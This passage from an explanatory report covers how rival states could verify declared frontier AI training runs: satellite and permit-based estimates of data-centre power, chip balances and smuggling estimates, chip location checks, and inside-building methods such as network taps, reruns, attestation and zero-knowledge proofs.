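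IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) / cooling overhead,

where IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment uses, and the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. They then divide by the power that each chip needs, with its share of the server, to estimate the number of chips.

Epoch's analysts estimated the cooling capacity of a Google building in Omaha at 210.5 megawatts, based on its seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The water flow given in a permit document implied almost exactly the same capacity. The method is less accurate elsewhere. In comparisons with other evidence, its results fell between 77 and 118 per cent of the reference value, though Epoch had tuned the model partly on those cases. Epoch expects 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so if it estimates 100 megawatts,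 the true figure is probably between about 70 and 140. Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and arrived at 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

The method also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a data centre in Inner Mongolia from 8 October 2023, when builders began to clear the land. By June 2025 the first building was running. Analysts could tell because a satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, so a turning fan leaves a coloured blur. In March 2026 they saw water vapour over some of the towers, and in May they saw cars parked outside another building that had started up. By 18 August the site had an estimated 170 megawatts of IT power and the computing power of 81,000 H100s, twice as much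 as in May. A rival that watched the site from the start would have had 20 months' warning before the first building was running.

Estimating computing capacity from power requires knowing which chips a data centre uses, and satellites cannot see them. Epoch AI assumes that Horinger uses Huawei's Ascend chips, which need about 2.1 kilowatts to do the work of one H100. An analyst who assumed Nvidia B200s, which need about 0.9 kilowatts, would estimate the same building's capacity at about 190,000 H100s, more than double the Ascend-based figure. Under the Ascend assumption, Horinger has only 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, but an American official who misjudged the chips could badly misjudge that gap.

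Infrared images add evidence that a building is in use. Wasil and colleagues consider them particularly promising for finding concealed sites, because large amounts of heat are hard to hide. Epoch uses thermal images from drones to find out when data centres start operating, but flying a drone over a rival's territory requires permission, and thermal images from orbit usually show less detail. Heat also reveals little about what the machines are doing, since cryptocurrency mines produce a lot of it too.

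### Permits and power supplies

Permit applications reveal a lot about American data centres. Diesel backup generators pollute the air, so local authorities require a permit for them, and the application often gives the number of generators, the address, the owner and the plans for further buildings. Epoch had six sources for the power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and the analysts settled on 147. Permits are better evidence of what a company plans than of what it builds. Microsoft paused work on the second phase of Fairwater in January 2025, and an analyst with only the documents would have expected that phase to be completed too early.

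Such documents are unevenly available, even within the United States. In China, Epoch used a local government announcement that the acceptance filing for the second building in Horinger's western zone was complete, and assumed that Huawei would need another three months to install the servers. This imbalance favours China, whose analysts can read American permits online, so a fair agreement might require both sides to exchange building and grid documents for declared sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests also using records from the suppliers of a data centre's many other specialised parts.

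Electricity use can expose physically implausible claims. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, describes a Bangkok firm that reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of AI servers. These would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. This does not prove where the servers went, but it is a good reason to investigate. Wasil and colleagues think that a single site's energy use could indicate roughly how many operations its chips had performed. They expect such coarse measurements to catch only large violations, and a foreign government might have to spy to get the grid data.

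### Sites that nobody declared

Confirming a site at a known address is much easier than finding one that a state has left out of its declaration. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 possible mechanisms and groups those for covert projects separately from those for declared organisations and chips.

Epoch's open database gives some idea of what a small team can find. In September 2026 it covered 86 sites with about 44 per cent of the world's AI compute, and by 3 December its coverage had reached 46 per cent. The range is wide, from 30 to 79 per cent, because the world total is an estimate. Most of the sites are in the United States. Epoch began with the largest sites, and it warns that many data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold a lot of compute. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious cooling fans outside.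 Company directories and public maps fill some gaps, but FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* cautions that they vary in completeness and accuracy. Intelligence agencies have better satellites and more analysts, so a large state can probably find at least as much as Epoch has.

Whether satellites can detect a data center depends more on its size than on the effort put into the search. *How to Catch a GPU* puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s. The run in the sample notice, at about 29 megawatts, is above that limit, but it would fall below if the developer spread it over a year. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, and there are far more buildings of that size to rule out.

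*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) treats this as a sampling problem and estimates how many random inspections would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one part of a hidden network. The number is roughly 3/f, where f is the share of candidate buildings that contain hidden chips. If one building in 100 does, inspectors need about 300 visits. If one in 1,000 does, they need about 3,000, which no state would allow. Dividing a network into smaller pieces creates more pieces to find, but it also adds many more candidate buildings without hidden chips. Inspectors therefore need other evidence to shorten the list, and the chip trade is the most promising source.

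### Working out a chip balance

Frontier chips depend on very few companies besides TSMC. Three companies make the fast memory these chips need, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that if a monitor could follow every new chip from the factory to a declared building, it would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

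For one country, the balance is

remainder = made or imported − exported − retired − declared.

The remainder is the number of chips that ought to exist but that nobody has declared. The figures below are invented.

| | Chips | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| **Made or imported** | 1,000,000 | ± 50,000 |
| **Exported** | 250,000 | ± 25,000 |
| **Retired** | 50,000 | ± 25,000 |
| **Declared** | 650,000 | ± 5,000 |
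| **Remainder** | 50,000 | ± 61,000 |

If the errors are independent, the uncertainty of the remainder is the square root of the sum of their squares. Here it is larger than the remainder, so the figures are consistent with no chips being missing. If 50,000 chips are missing, they would be enough for a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days, with 18,000 to spare. If factory records reduced the first uncertainty to 10,000, and better trade and scrap records reduced the next two to 5,000 each, the total would fall to about 13,000, and a gap of 50,000 chips would be hard to attribute to error.

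Current public data are nowhere near that good. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China as a whole and about 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Most of those 4.5 million chips are probably doing ordinary commercial work, but a hidden cluster of 32,000 would make up less than 1 per cent of the total. The figures also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimates that new computing capacity is doubling every nine months, and that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026.

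Accounting for one company's chips can be equally hard. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm that rents chips to Chinese customers, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the firm at the US government's request, it found about 86,000, according to Grunewald. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the rest, but gave no number. Megaspeed denies smuggling. But two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited reportedly said that they did not have Megaspeed's servers. So even a supplier with full sales records and access to the buildings has not produced a count that satisfies outsiders. An international monitor would need to publish its counting method, or at least show it to both governments.

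### Customs records and the smuggling estimate

The exporting and importing countries each record a shipment, so a monitor can compare their figures. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, treats the gap as consistent with smuggling on that scale. The gap is not conclusive evidence, because trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons. For example, one country may record where goods were made and the other where they were sent next.

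Individual documents provide more certain evidence but reveal much less of the trade. In *Covert Compute*, a study for the non-profit research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about half a year, for $1.7 million. Trade data also showed 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Kondi considers it almost certain that these findings understate the trade, since they include only chips that the documents name.

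The full scale of chip smuggling can only be estimated. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. At 32,000 chips per run, that is enough for about 14 large runs at once, if the chips were comparable to H100s and someone gathered them together. Tavenner equates their total compute to that of one or two leading supercomputers of early 2026. Both comparisons are fair, but they give rather different impressions of the scale.

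The estimate could come from either of two studies. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates 466,000 chips, equivalent to about 660,000 H100s because many were newer models. It also reports an earlier estimate by the newsletter ChinaTalk of 378,000 chips, equivalent to 452,000 H100s. Measured in H100s, the same rule gives 14 runs for ChinaTalk's estimate and about 21 for Epoch's. Epoch's range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents gives 9 to 50 runs.

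The range is this wide because nobody can observe the smuggling that succeeds. Epoch counted about 157,000 allegedly diverted chips from indictments and press reports. It then assumed that investigators had noticed between 10 and 80 per cent of the trade, with a central guess of 25 per cent based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. As a check, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by their likely sales. The first method gave the equivalent of 530,000 H100s and the second 700,000. The similarity is somewhat reassuring, though both methods use loose assumptions and some of the same chips may appear in both sets of reports. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

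Many smuggled chips are probably spread among universities and businesses that have no frontier project, rather than concentrated in 14 secret clusters. Reporters who spoke to Chinese sellers heard of companies that ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and of one order for 2,000. The estimate also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, generally legally. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. A balance based only on location would assign the rented chips to Malaysia or Singapore, so the duty to declare a run should also apply to the developer, wherever its chips are.

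### Checking where a chip is

A monitor could also try to check a chip's location directly. US authorities have done this covertly, hiding tracking devices in selected shipments that seemed likely to be diverted to China, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Hidden trackers can expose a smuggling route, but they aren't a way to keep track of millions of chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make location checks a routine requirement.

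The leading technique for verifying a chip's location measures how long the chip takes to answer a message. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a trusted server in 10 milliseconds, the message and reply can have covered at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A chip that answers a server in Singapore that quickly can't be in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away. A slow answer proves very little, because a busy network also causes delays. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that the method is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough to enforce export controls.

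CSET's researchers compared five kinds of location check, and only physical inspection and timed messages met their requirements of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspection never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed messages did. Because these were simulations, the accuracy of timed messages against a determined state remains to be shown. According to Scher and Thiergart, the main weakness is that anyone who extracted the secret digital key a chip uses to prove its identity could make another device answer in its place.

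Location checks would suit a declaration system fairly well, because the owners of declared chips have agreed to cooperate. If a chip failed to respond, its owner would need to explain why. But both sides would have to accept the trusted servers used for the checks. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chips contained tracking functions, so Beijing would be very unlikely to accept an American system. Confirming a chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might serve an American company's regional customers, or might belong to a training cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China.

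### People, publications and intelligence services

Hiring can reveal a project that buildings do not. If a company suddenly recruits engineers who know how to link tens of thousands of chips, or if leading researchers leave their universities for an employer they will not name, a new project is probably starting. A halt in publishing can also be a sign. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin, correctly, that they must be working on a bomb. The same inference would be weaker today, since AI companies keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, of which six would use satellites but only two would monitor where AI researchers work. Nobody has yet shown how often changes in hiring or publishing predict a large training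 run, so a monitor should treat them as a reason to look more closely.

Financial records can sometimes link particular chips to their user, which satellite images cannot do. According to Grunewald, Chinese financing filings indicate that Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents restricted Nvidia servers in China that are owned by a drone distributor. Moonshot disputes the filings. Wasil and colleagues propose that banks flag unusual purchases of AI hardware, as they already do with suspected money laundering. This would not catch purchases that a government makes through a secret budget.

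Insiders know the most about a project, and rewards could encourage them to report what they know. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who reported misuse of customer funds at Merrill Lynch received $83 million between them. A similar reward might well attract an engineer at an American company. But an engineer in a Chinese state laboratory, or an American with a security clearance, would risk prosecution for espionage by contacting a foreign monitor. The method is therefore weakest for state and classified projects, which concern rivals most.

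Intelligence services can intercept messages, recruit sources and break into networks, so they are the only outside observers with a real chance of learning what a training run is for. Their record is mixed. In October 2002, US agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but searchers found no stockpiles of either after the invasion. In early 2022, the agencies correctly warned that Russia was about to attack Ukraine. Satellite images of activity on the ground contributed to both judgments, but the hard part was working out what each government had or intended.

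Secret evidence is also difficult to use in a shared system. A government that accuses its rival of an undeclared run may have to reveal a source to prove the charge, and the rival can dismiss the charge if it doesn't. The government can still use intelligence to decide which building to ask about, then rely on evidence that both sides are allowed to see. In Daley's scheme, the technical office would handle that request.

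### How much of the notice a rival could confirm

Chinese analysts with good satellites could confirm that the building in Texas exists and that its cooling equipment suits a load of about 29 megawatts. With Epoch's usual margin of error, the true load might be from 21 to 41 megawatts, which would support between 10,000 and 20,000 B200s. Over 90 days, those chips could perform between 7 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^26 operations. The declared 14,000 chips and 10^26 operations are therefore plausible, but the analysts would have reason to doubt a notice that understated the site's capacity fivefold.

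Outside observers could not confirm that training began on 1 March, because the fans would also have been turning in February if the chips were serving customers then. Satellites would show the same building whether the run produced a chatbot or a tool for military hackers, and whether or not the company carried out its safety tests. Observers might not even be able to identify the developer. After months of work on a site, Epoch sometimes does not know who uses it or how much of it they use, because the contracts are secret. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses its compute unless the companies that supply it check who their customers are.

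Outside checks are good at detecting large sites and roughly estimating their size, but they reveal little of what makes one training run more worrying than another. A state that wanted to hide a run would find it easier to mislabel work at a declared data centre than to build a secret one. To detect mislabelling, the monitor needs evidence from the chips, the network or the people inside the building.

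## Checking declarations inside data centres

If the company in Texas let a Chinese inspector into the building, the inspector could count the 14,000 chips and compare the total with the notice. The inspector could not tell whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' questions, because the cabinets look and sound the same either way. A screen in the control room would be little help, because the owner's software controls what it shows. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025), a person in the same room as a computer can learn "essentially nothing" about its calculations without an array of tools.

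The inspector needs a record of chip activity that the owner cannot alter afterwards, a way to test that record against the work itself, and an explanation for any chip time the record leaves out. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers outside checks necessary even where developers must report on themselves.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and four colleagues divide the task into four claims that a monitor has to check:

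- The declared work took place as described.
- It had the properties that the rules require, such as a safety test before release.
- Known sites did no large undeclared work.
- No large sites, or large scattered collections of chips, are hidden.

For the Texas notice, the first claim is that the chips spent 10^26 operations training the declared model. The third is that they did no other sizeable computation during the 90 days. A state that wanted to cheat would falsify whichever claim the monitor checks worst. If the monitor would expose a false description 95 per cent of the time but a hidden site only 40 per cent of the time, the system would catch a careful cheat only about 40 per cent of the time.

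Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checking that could cover these claims. Three rely on devices: security features inside the AI chips, taps on the network cables, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence services. In principle, each layer could check all four claims on its own, so the others would serve as backup. The layers apply only to work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months.

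### Evidence from chips, cables and power meters

A chip can keep a record of its own work. A feature called *secure boot* allows it to start only with approved system software. That software can log what the chip does and sign the log with a secret key stored in the hardware. The signed log is called an *attestation*, and it might record that a particular program and data set produced a particular model. This is the most direct evidence available, since every other layer of checks relies on inferring the calculation from outside.

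The signature may not be trustworthy. Manufacturers design AI chips for speed, outsiders cannot easily confirm that a factory built a chip as designed, and engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this general type. Baker and colleagues think the security features in current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to withstand a determined state. Replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

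A *network tap* copies the data that passes between machines, so that a monitor can compare it with the traffic that the declared work should produce. Engineers can add taps to existing data centres and design them for security alone. Tapping every link between chips would be the most thorough approach, but much of the linking equipment is proprietary or comes in the same package as the chip, and its makers would have to redesign it. Taps on cables farther from the chips are easier to install but cover less of the traffic. They are also useless if the owner encrypts the data and keeps the key.

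An *analog sensor* measures something physical, usually the power the chips draw. If a site uses more power than its declared work needs, or the work takes longer than it should, the chips may be doing undeclared work. The sensors can be simple, and their crude readings protect commercial secrets. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers that FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held in May, describes this as an advantage for international use.

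The same imprecision leaves room for cheating. If power readings at the Texas site were uncertain by 10 per cent, an operator could hide the work of 1,400 chips, which could perform 10^25 operations in 90 days, enough to reach the EU's reporting threshold. Placing a sensor on every chip would reduce the error, but covering the world's AI data centres would require making and installing millions of devices. Power readings also do not identify a model, so Baker and colleagues combine them with reruns, in which trusted computers repeat randomly chosen pieces of the declared work to check whether the results match.

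### Evidence from people

Baker and colleagues propose letting employees read some of their employer's declarations in confidence so that they can spot false ones. Employees would regularly meet the monitor's representatives in person. If everyone attends these meetings, attendance does not mark anyone as an informer. The programme could also accept anonymous reports.

Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, so states could start them sooner than measures that depend on chips or cables. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors, excluding Microsoft's staff, and Google's paper on Gemini names 1,254. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94 per cent chance of at least one report. If only 20 people knew, the chance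 would be 18 per cent, and probably less in practice, because a state would choose those 20 for their loyalty and watch them closely. The number who need to know is also likely to fall as AI takes over more of the engineering.

Interviews can expose a violation that nobody intends to reveal, for example when two engineers give different accounts of the same week. Inspectors in other fields have long used interviews, and a list of agreed topics can keep the questions away from trade secrets. Interviews fail when staff lie well, and more reliable lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse the technology.

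Intelligence services also matter, because the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies rather than its own inspectors. But smaller states would have to rely on larger states' agencies.

People also make the devices harder to defeat, because anyone who wanted to alter a chip's design or tamper with a tap would need skilled accomplices, and any of them could talk. But the six layers are probably not fully independent, since a small and loyal team could defeat all three layers based on people. If each layer had an even chance of missing a violation, and the chances were unrelated, all six would miss it less than 2 per cent of the time. If the three layers based on people always failed together, the figure would rise to about 6 per cent.

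### One check from start to finish

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes how a monitor could combine taps with reruns. The paper is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and it invites experts to point out its mistakes. It assumes the hardest case, in which two rival governments each control their own companies and each would like to steal the other's secrets. The design follows a single customer's request:

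1. The request enters a group of AI chips over a fibre-optic cable, and the answer leaves the same way. A glass splitter diverts a copy of the light to a tap, which records everything on the cable without separating this request from other traffic.
2. The tap converts each batch of data into a *hash*, a short string that serves as a fingerprint. Anyone who has the data can recompute the hash, but nobody can work back from the hash to the data, and changing a single character produces a different hash.
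3. The hashes go to the monitor, and the data stay with the owner. The hashes are a *commitment*, because the owner can no longer change the data without being found out. The owner also lists what each stretch of data contains.
4. Later, perhaps months later, the monitor picks some hashes at random. The owner has to bring the matching data into a sealed facility inside the same data centre.
5. Computers in the facility confirm that the data fit the hashes. They then run the declared model on the same request and compare the result with the recorded answer.
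6. Further software examines whether the work was allowed, for example whether the model was one that the owner had declared.
7. At least three sets of computers carry out these steps separately. The owner trusts one set, the monitor trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. An answer leaves the facility only if all of them agree, and by default it contains little more than the hashes that the monitor asked about.

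If the owner cannot produce the data, or the data do not match the hash, the owner fails the check. If the data match but the rerun gives a different result, the owner may have lied about the work or the equipment may have malfunctioned, so the two sides investigate. They also investigate if the three sets of computers disagree, in which case the check produces no answer.

The design uses a triple set of computers because rival states are unlikely ever to agree on a chip that both trust. Cankaya points out that nuclear arms control researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could rely on, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. In this design, both sides need to inspect only analog parts, such as glass splitters, one-way links and enclosures, which contain no logic that could conceal a function.

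Rerunning a calculation requires fast AI chips, and the monitor may not trust any that are available. The design gives an untrusted chip the inputs but withholds the owner's claimed answer. A small, simple device that the monitor trusts then compares the chip's answer with the owner's. Because a compromised chip would not have the owner's answer, it would have to do the calculation to produce a match.

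Rerunning a computation can give a slightly different result even when nobody has cheated, because AI chips round their results and adding the same numbers in a different order changes the total slightly. Cankaya proposes that the owner record the few things that affect the rounding: the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips and how many requests they handled together. With those details, a computer of a different type can reproduce the original result exactly.

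The checks work only if the traffic passes through the taps, so guards, cameras and sensors would have to monitor the building continuously for other routes that data could take in or out. Cankaya thinks such leaks could realistically be limited to very low speeds but not eliminated.

The design works better for inference than for the training run in the Texas notice. A group of a few hundred chips can answer customers by itself, so taps around it capture the requests and replies. Chips that train a model together exchange enormous amounts of data, so the taps must either surround the entire cluster or keep up with its fastest internal cables. A comment under *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, the forum version of the draft, suggests starting with inference and auditing finished models until checks on training are ready. Such audits come too late for a rival that wants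 warning before a model exists.

### How many records to check

If a share p of the records is false and the monitor checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 1 per cent and n is 300, the chance of missing them all is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, so the monitor has about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one.

| Records checked | Chance of a catch if 1% are false | Chance of a catch if 0.1% are false |
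|---|---|---|
| **100** | 63% | 10% |
| **300** | 95% | 26% |
| **1,000** | More than 99.9% | 63% |
| **3,000** | Almost 100% | 95% |

The formula does not include the total number of records. In one of Cankaya's examples, 200,000 chips handle 17 billion requests a day, so 300 checks would cover about one request in 57 million. Computers can rerun 300 requests every day, whereas visiting 300 buildings to find a hidden cluster would be a huge undertaking.

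One per cent of a large fleet is still a lot of computing. For OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, it is equivalent to 17,000 H100s, which could perform about 5 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. A secret run of 10^25 operations would need only about 3,200 chips over that period, or 0.19 per cent of the fleet. If each record represents the same amount of chip time, 300 checks would have only a 43 per cent chance of detecting such a run on the first day, but repeating them daily would raise the chance to 98 per cent within a week. Frequent small audits therefore suit this problem, because a violation has to continue for weeks to be useful.

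These figures assume that checks detect every false record they examine. If they detected only half, the 95 per cent in the first example would fall to 78 per cent. False alarms may be worse politically. Suppose that one honest record in 1,000 fails because of rounding or a faulty cable. An audit of 300 records would then raise at least one false alarm 26 per cent of the time, so with daily audits an honest state would come under suspicion about one day in four.

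Sampling also tests only what the taps recorded. Monitors would have to detect any work that left no trace in the traffic through unexplained power use or chip time. They could also fill a machine's memory with random data, leaving no room for a model. To check that the data is still there, they would request pieces of it at unpredictable moments and measure how quickly the pieces arrive. Cankaya estimates that filling the working memory of a group of chips would take tens of minutes, and that filling its disk drives would take hours. This method could help a company show that a cluster is idle, which satellite images and chip counts cannot do.

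### Mathematical proof as an alternative

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone show that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the private data behind it. The data's owner would produce the proof, and the monitor could check it on any computer, so no machine the monitor controls would handle the owner's secrets. Dong writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, that modern cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. That is true in principle, but the proofs are slow to produce.

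A system called zkLLM needed 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. Proving every request this way would be impractical, but proving 300 randomly chosen requests a day would take only 67 chip-hours, which three chips could handle. Cankaya assumes that proving time rises with the square root of model size, as zkLLM's tests suggested. A model 100 times larger would then need about 28 chips for the same daily audit. No one has demonstrated such proofs on a model of that size, but according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, progress over the past two years has made real-time proofs for frontier models increasingly plausible in the coming years.

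Training is much harder to prove. Existing systems prove a whole-number version of the calculation, but the chips use rounded decimals. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang consider this substitution acceptable for inference but not for training, where the purpose is to prove exactly which operations took place. They cite an earlier estimate that proving a whole training run would multiply its cost by about 500,000.

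Their own design, published in June 2026, avoids that burden by proving only a sample. Before training starts, the developer publishes hashes of the data, the model's structure and its initial weights. During the run, the developer's chips publish hashes of intermediate results, and network taps produce hashes of the traffic between machines. An auditor then picks a step at random. The developer repeats it and proves, without revealing the numbers, that the result fits all the hashes.

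Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run, excluding the cost of producing the proofs. They expect a working proof of concept in about three years, around mid-2029. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or models such as DeepSeek-V3 that activate only some of their parameters for each token. These omissions include much of how developers now build frontier AI, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues believe they can extend the design to cover them.

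### Whose hardware each side must trust

Attestation is the furthest along commercially. Recent Nvidia chips offer *confidential computing*, in which several parties supply encrypted data to a program they have all examined, and the chip runs the program and signs the result. The UK's AI Security Institute piloted this with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to test a model for safety without exposing the model or the test questions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers the technology usable now, on a limited scale, for work that is not very sensitive.

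The main obstacle to using attestation between the United States and China is who makes the chips. An attestation is only as trustworthy as the company that designed the chip and manages its keys. Chinese officials would have to trust Nvidia's signature on what happened in Texas, and American officials would have to trust Huawei's on what happened at its data centre in Horinger, even though each company depends on its own government's goodwill. Current versions of attestation also give limited protection against someone with physical access to the chip, which the owner of a data centre always has. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that they are usually impractical for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory.

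| | Taps and reruns | Zero-knowledge proofs | Chip attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost** | Target of under 10%, ideally under 1%, of the price of the monitored hardware | 67 chip-hours for 300 proofs on a 13-billion-parameter model | Low where chips already have the feature, very high if millions need replacing |
| **Maturity** | Early pilots | Small models for inference; training perhaps from 2029 | On sale, but doubtful against a hostile state |
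| **Whose hardware a state must trust** | Its own | None for the mathematics, but the taps that link a proof to real machines | The chip's designer and manufacturer |

Cankaya's cost figure for taps and reruns is a target, and nobody has measured the actual cost in a working data centre. Plan A, a proposal summarised by Rodriguez and Cox for an international agreement, gives estimates in the same range, with initial hardware costing single-digit billions and the cost of each new data centre rising by perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent.

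Taps and reruns look like the best of the three options for rival states, mainly because neither side has to rely on the other's chips. Attestation makes more sense among allies, or between a company and its own regulator. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that custom chips secure enough for states to rely on would take six to ten years to develop and install.

### What engineers had built by late 2026

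The most detailed measurements come from small systems. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100s and report that making every calculation exactly repeatable slowed training by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent. Computing the hashes added 1.6 to 3.3 per cent, which they hope to reduce to 0.5 to 1.5 per cent. But one common way of dividing a model among chips lost 64 to 89 per cent of its network bandwidth under the existing settings for repeatable results, and the team proposes writing new software to avoid this.

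They also calculated how much storage a developer would need. A snapshot of a model with 405 billion parameters takes up about 810 gigabytes, so keeping the last 100 training steps takes 81 terabytes, a modest amount for a large cluster. To answer a question about an earlier step, the developer would need either a complete archive or the means to repeat the run exactly from a saved point.

For inference, Cankaya has reproduced the exact results of a model with 4 billion parameters, using an emulator that imitates the original chip's rounding. The emulator is a proof of concept that nobody has yet optimised for speed. At the May workshop, Roy Rinberg of Harvard University presented another prototype that also overcomes the problem of results differing between runs. Researchers have also begun to test AI systems as inspectors. Hausenloy and Li had a version of Claude judge, from readings of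 a machine's power, temperature and memory use, whether the machine was training or running a model and roughly how large the model was.

Two companies are testing whole systems. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes its own pilot, which combines network taps and reruns on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Amodo is also working on memory tests and power analysis. Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers and given control of the test plan to a government-funded *red team*, a group whose job is to defeat the system. The red team publishes its findings even when they are unfavourable. Amodo's account gives no detection rates or false-alarm rates for either project. Because both companies develop such systems for a living, the red team's results will be better evidence than the companies' own optimistic claims.

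These tests still differ greatly from monitoring the Texas site. A rack holds perhaps a few dozen chips, compared with 14,000 in the notice, and its operators want the test to succeed. Taps are a mature technology. The operator of the Frankfurt stock exchange, for example, uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its traffic. But no one has yet shown that taps can resist a state that owns the building, wants to deceive the monitor and can secretly practise on copies of the equipment.

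### What states could use soon

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025) rated several kinds of AI agreement by how well states could check them at the time and how well they could after five years of serious effort. It concluded that states could already check agreements to pool resources in a joint project. They could also check agreements to share chips or knowledge about risks, provided the sending state could tolerate some danger of misuse. They could not yet check rules on what data centres compute, but would be able to after the five years. By then they might also be able to detect emergencies by monitoring computation, but their ability to check agreements on AI-enabled weapons would still be limited.

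The forecast rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers will be able to spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency. That makes the technical conclusion more convincing. The timetable depends on a large effort to design special-purpose monitoring devices, install them in data centres and build a shared data centre that both sides have verified. If that effort had begun at once, the five years would end in mid-2030. The 2026 pilots are a start, but much smaller than the effort Harack and colleagues had in mind.

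On 24 November 2026, a group of American, Chinese and European researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They say that the available mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will require more research, testing and contact with public authorities and industry. They also want the two countries to develop the technology in ways that both can trust. This sensibly adds to the Oxford report's emphasis on feasibility, because China might reject an American tap even if it worked perfectly.

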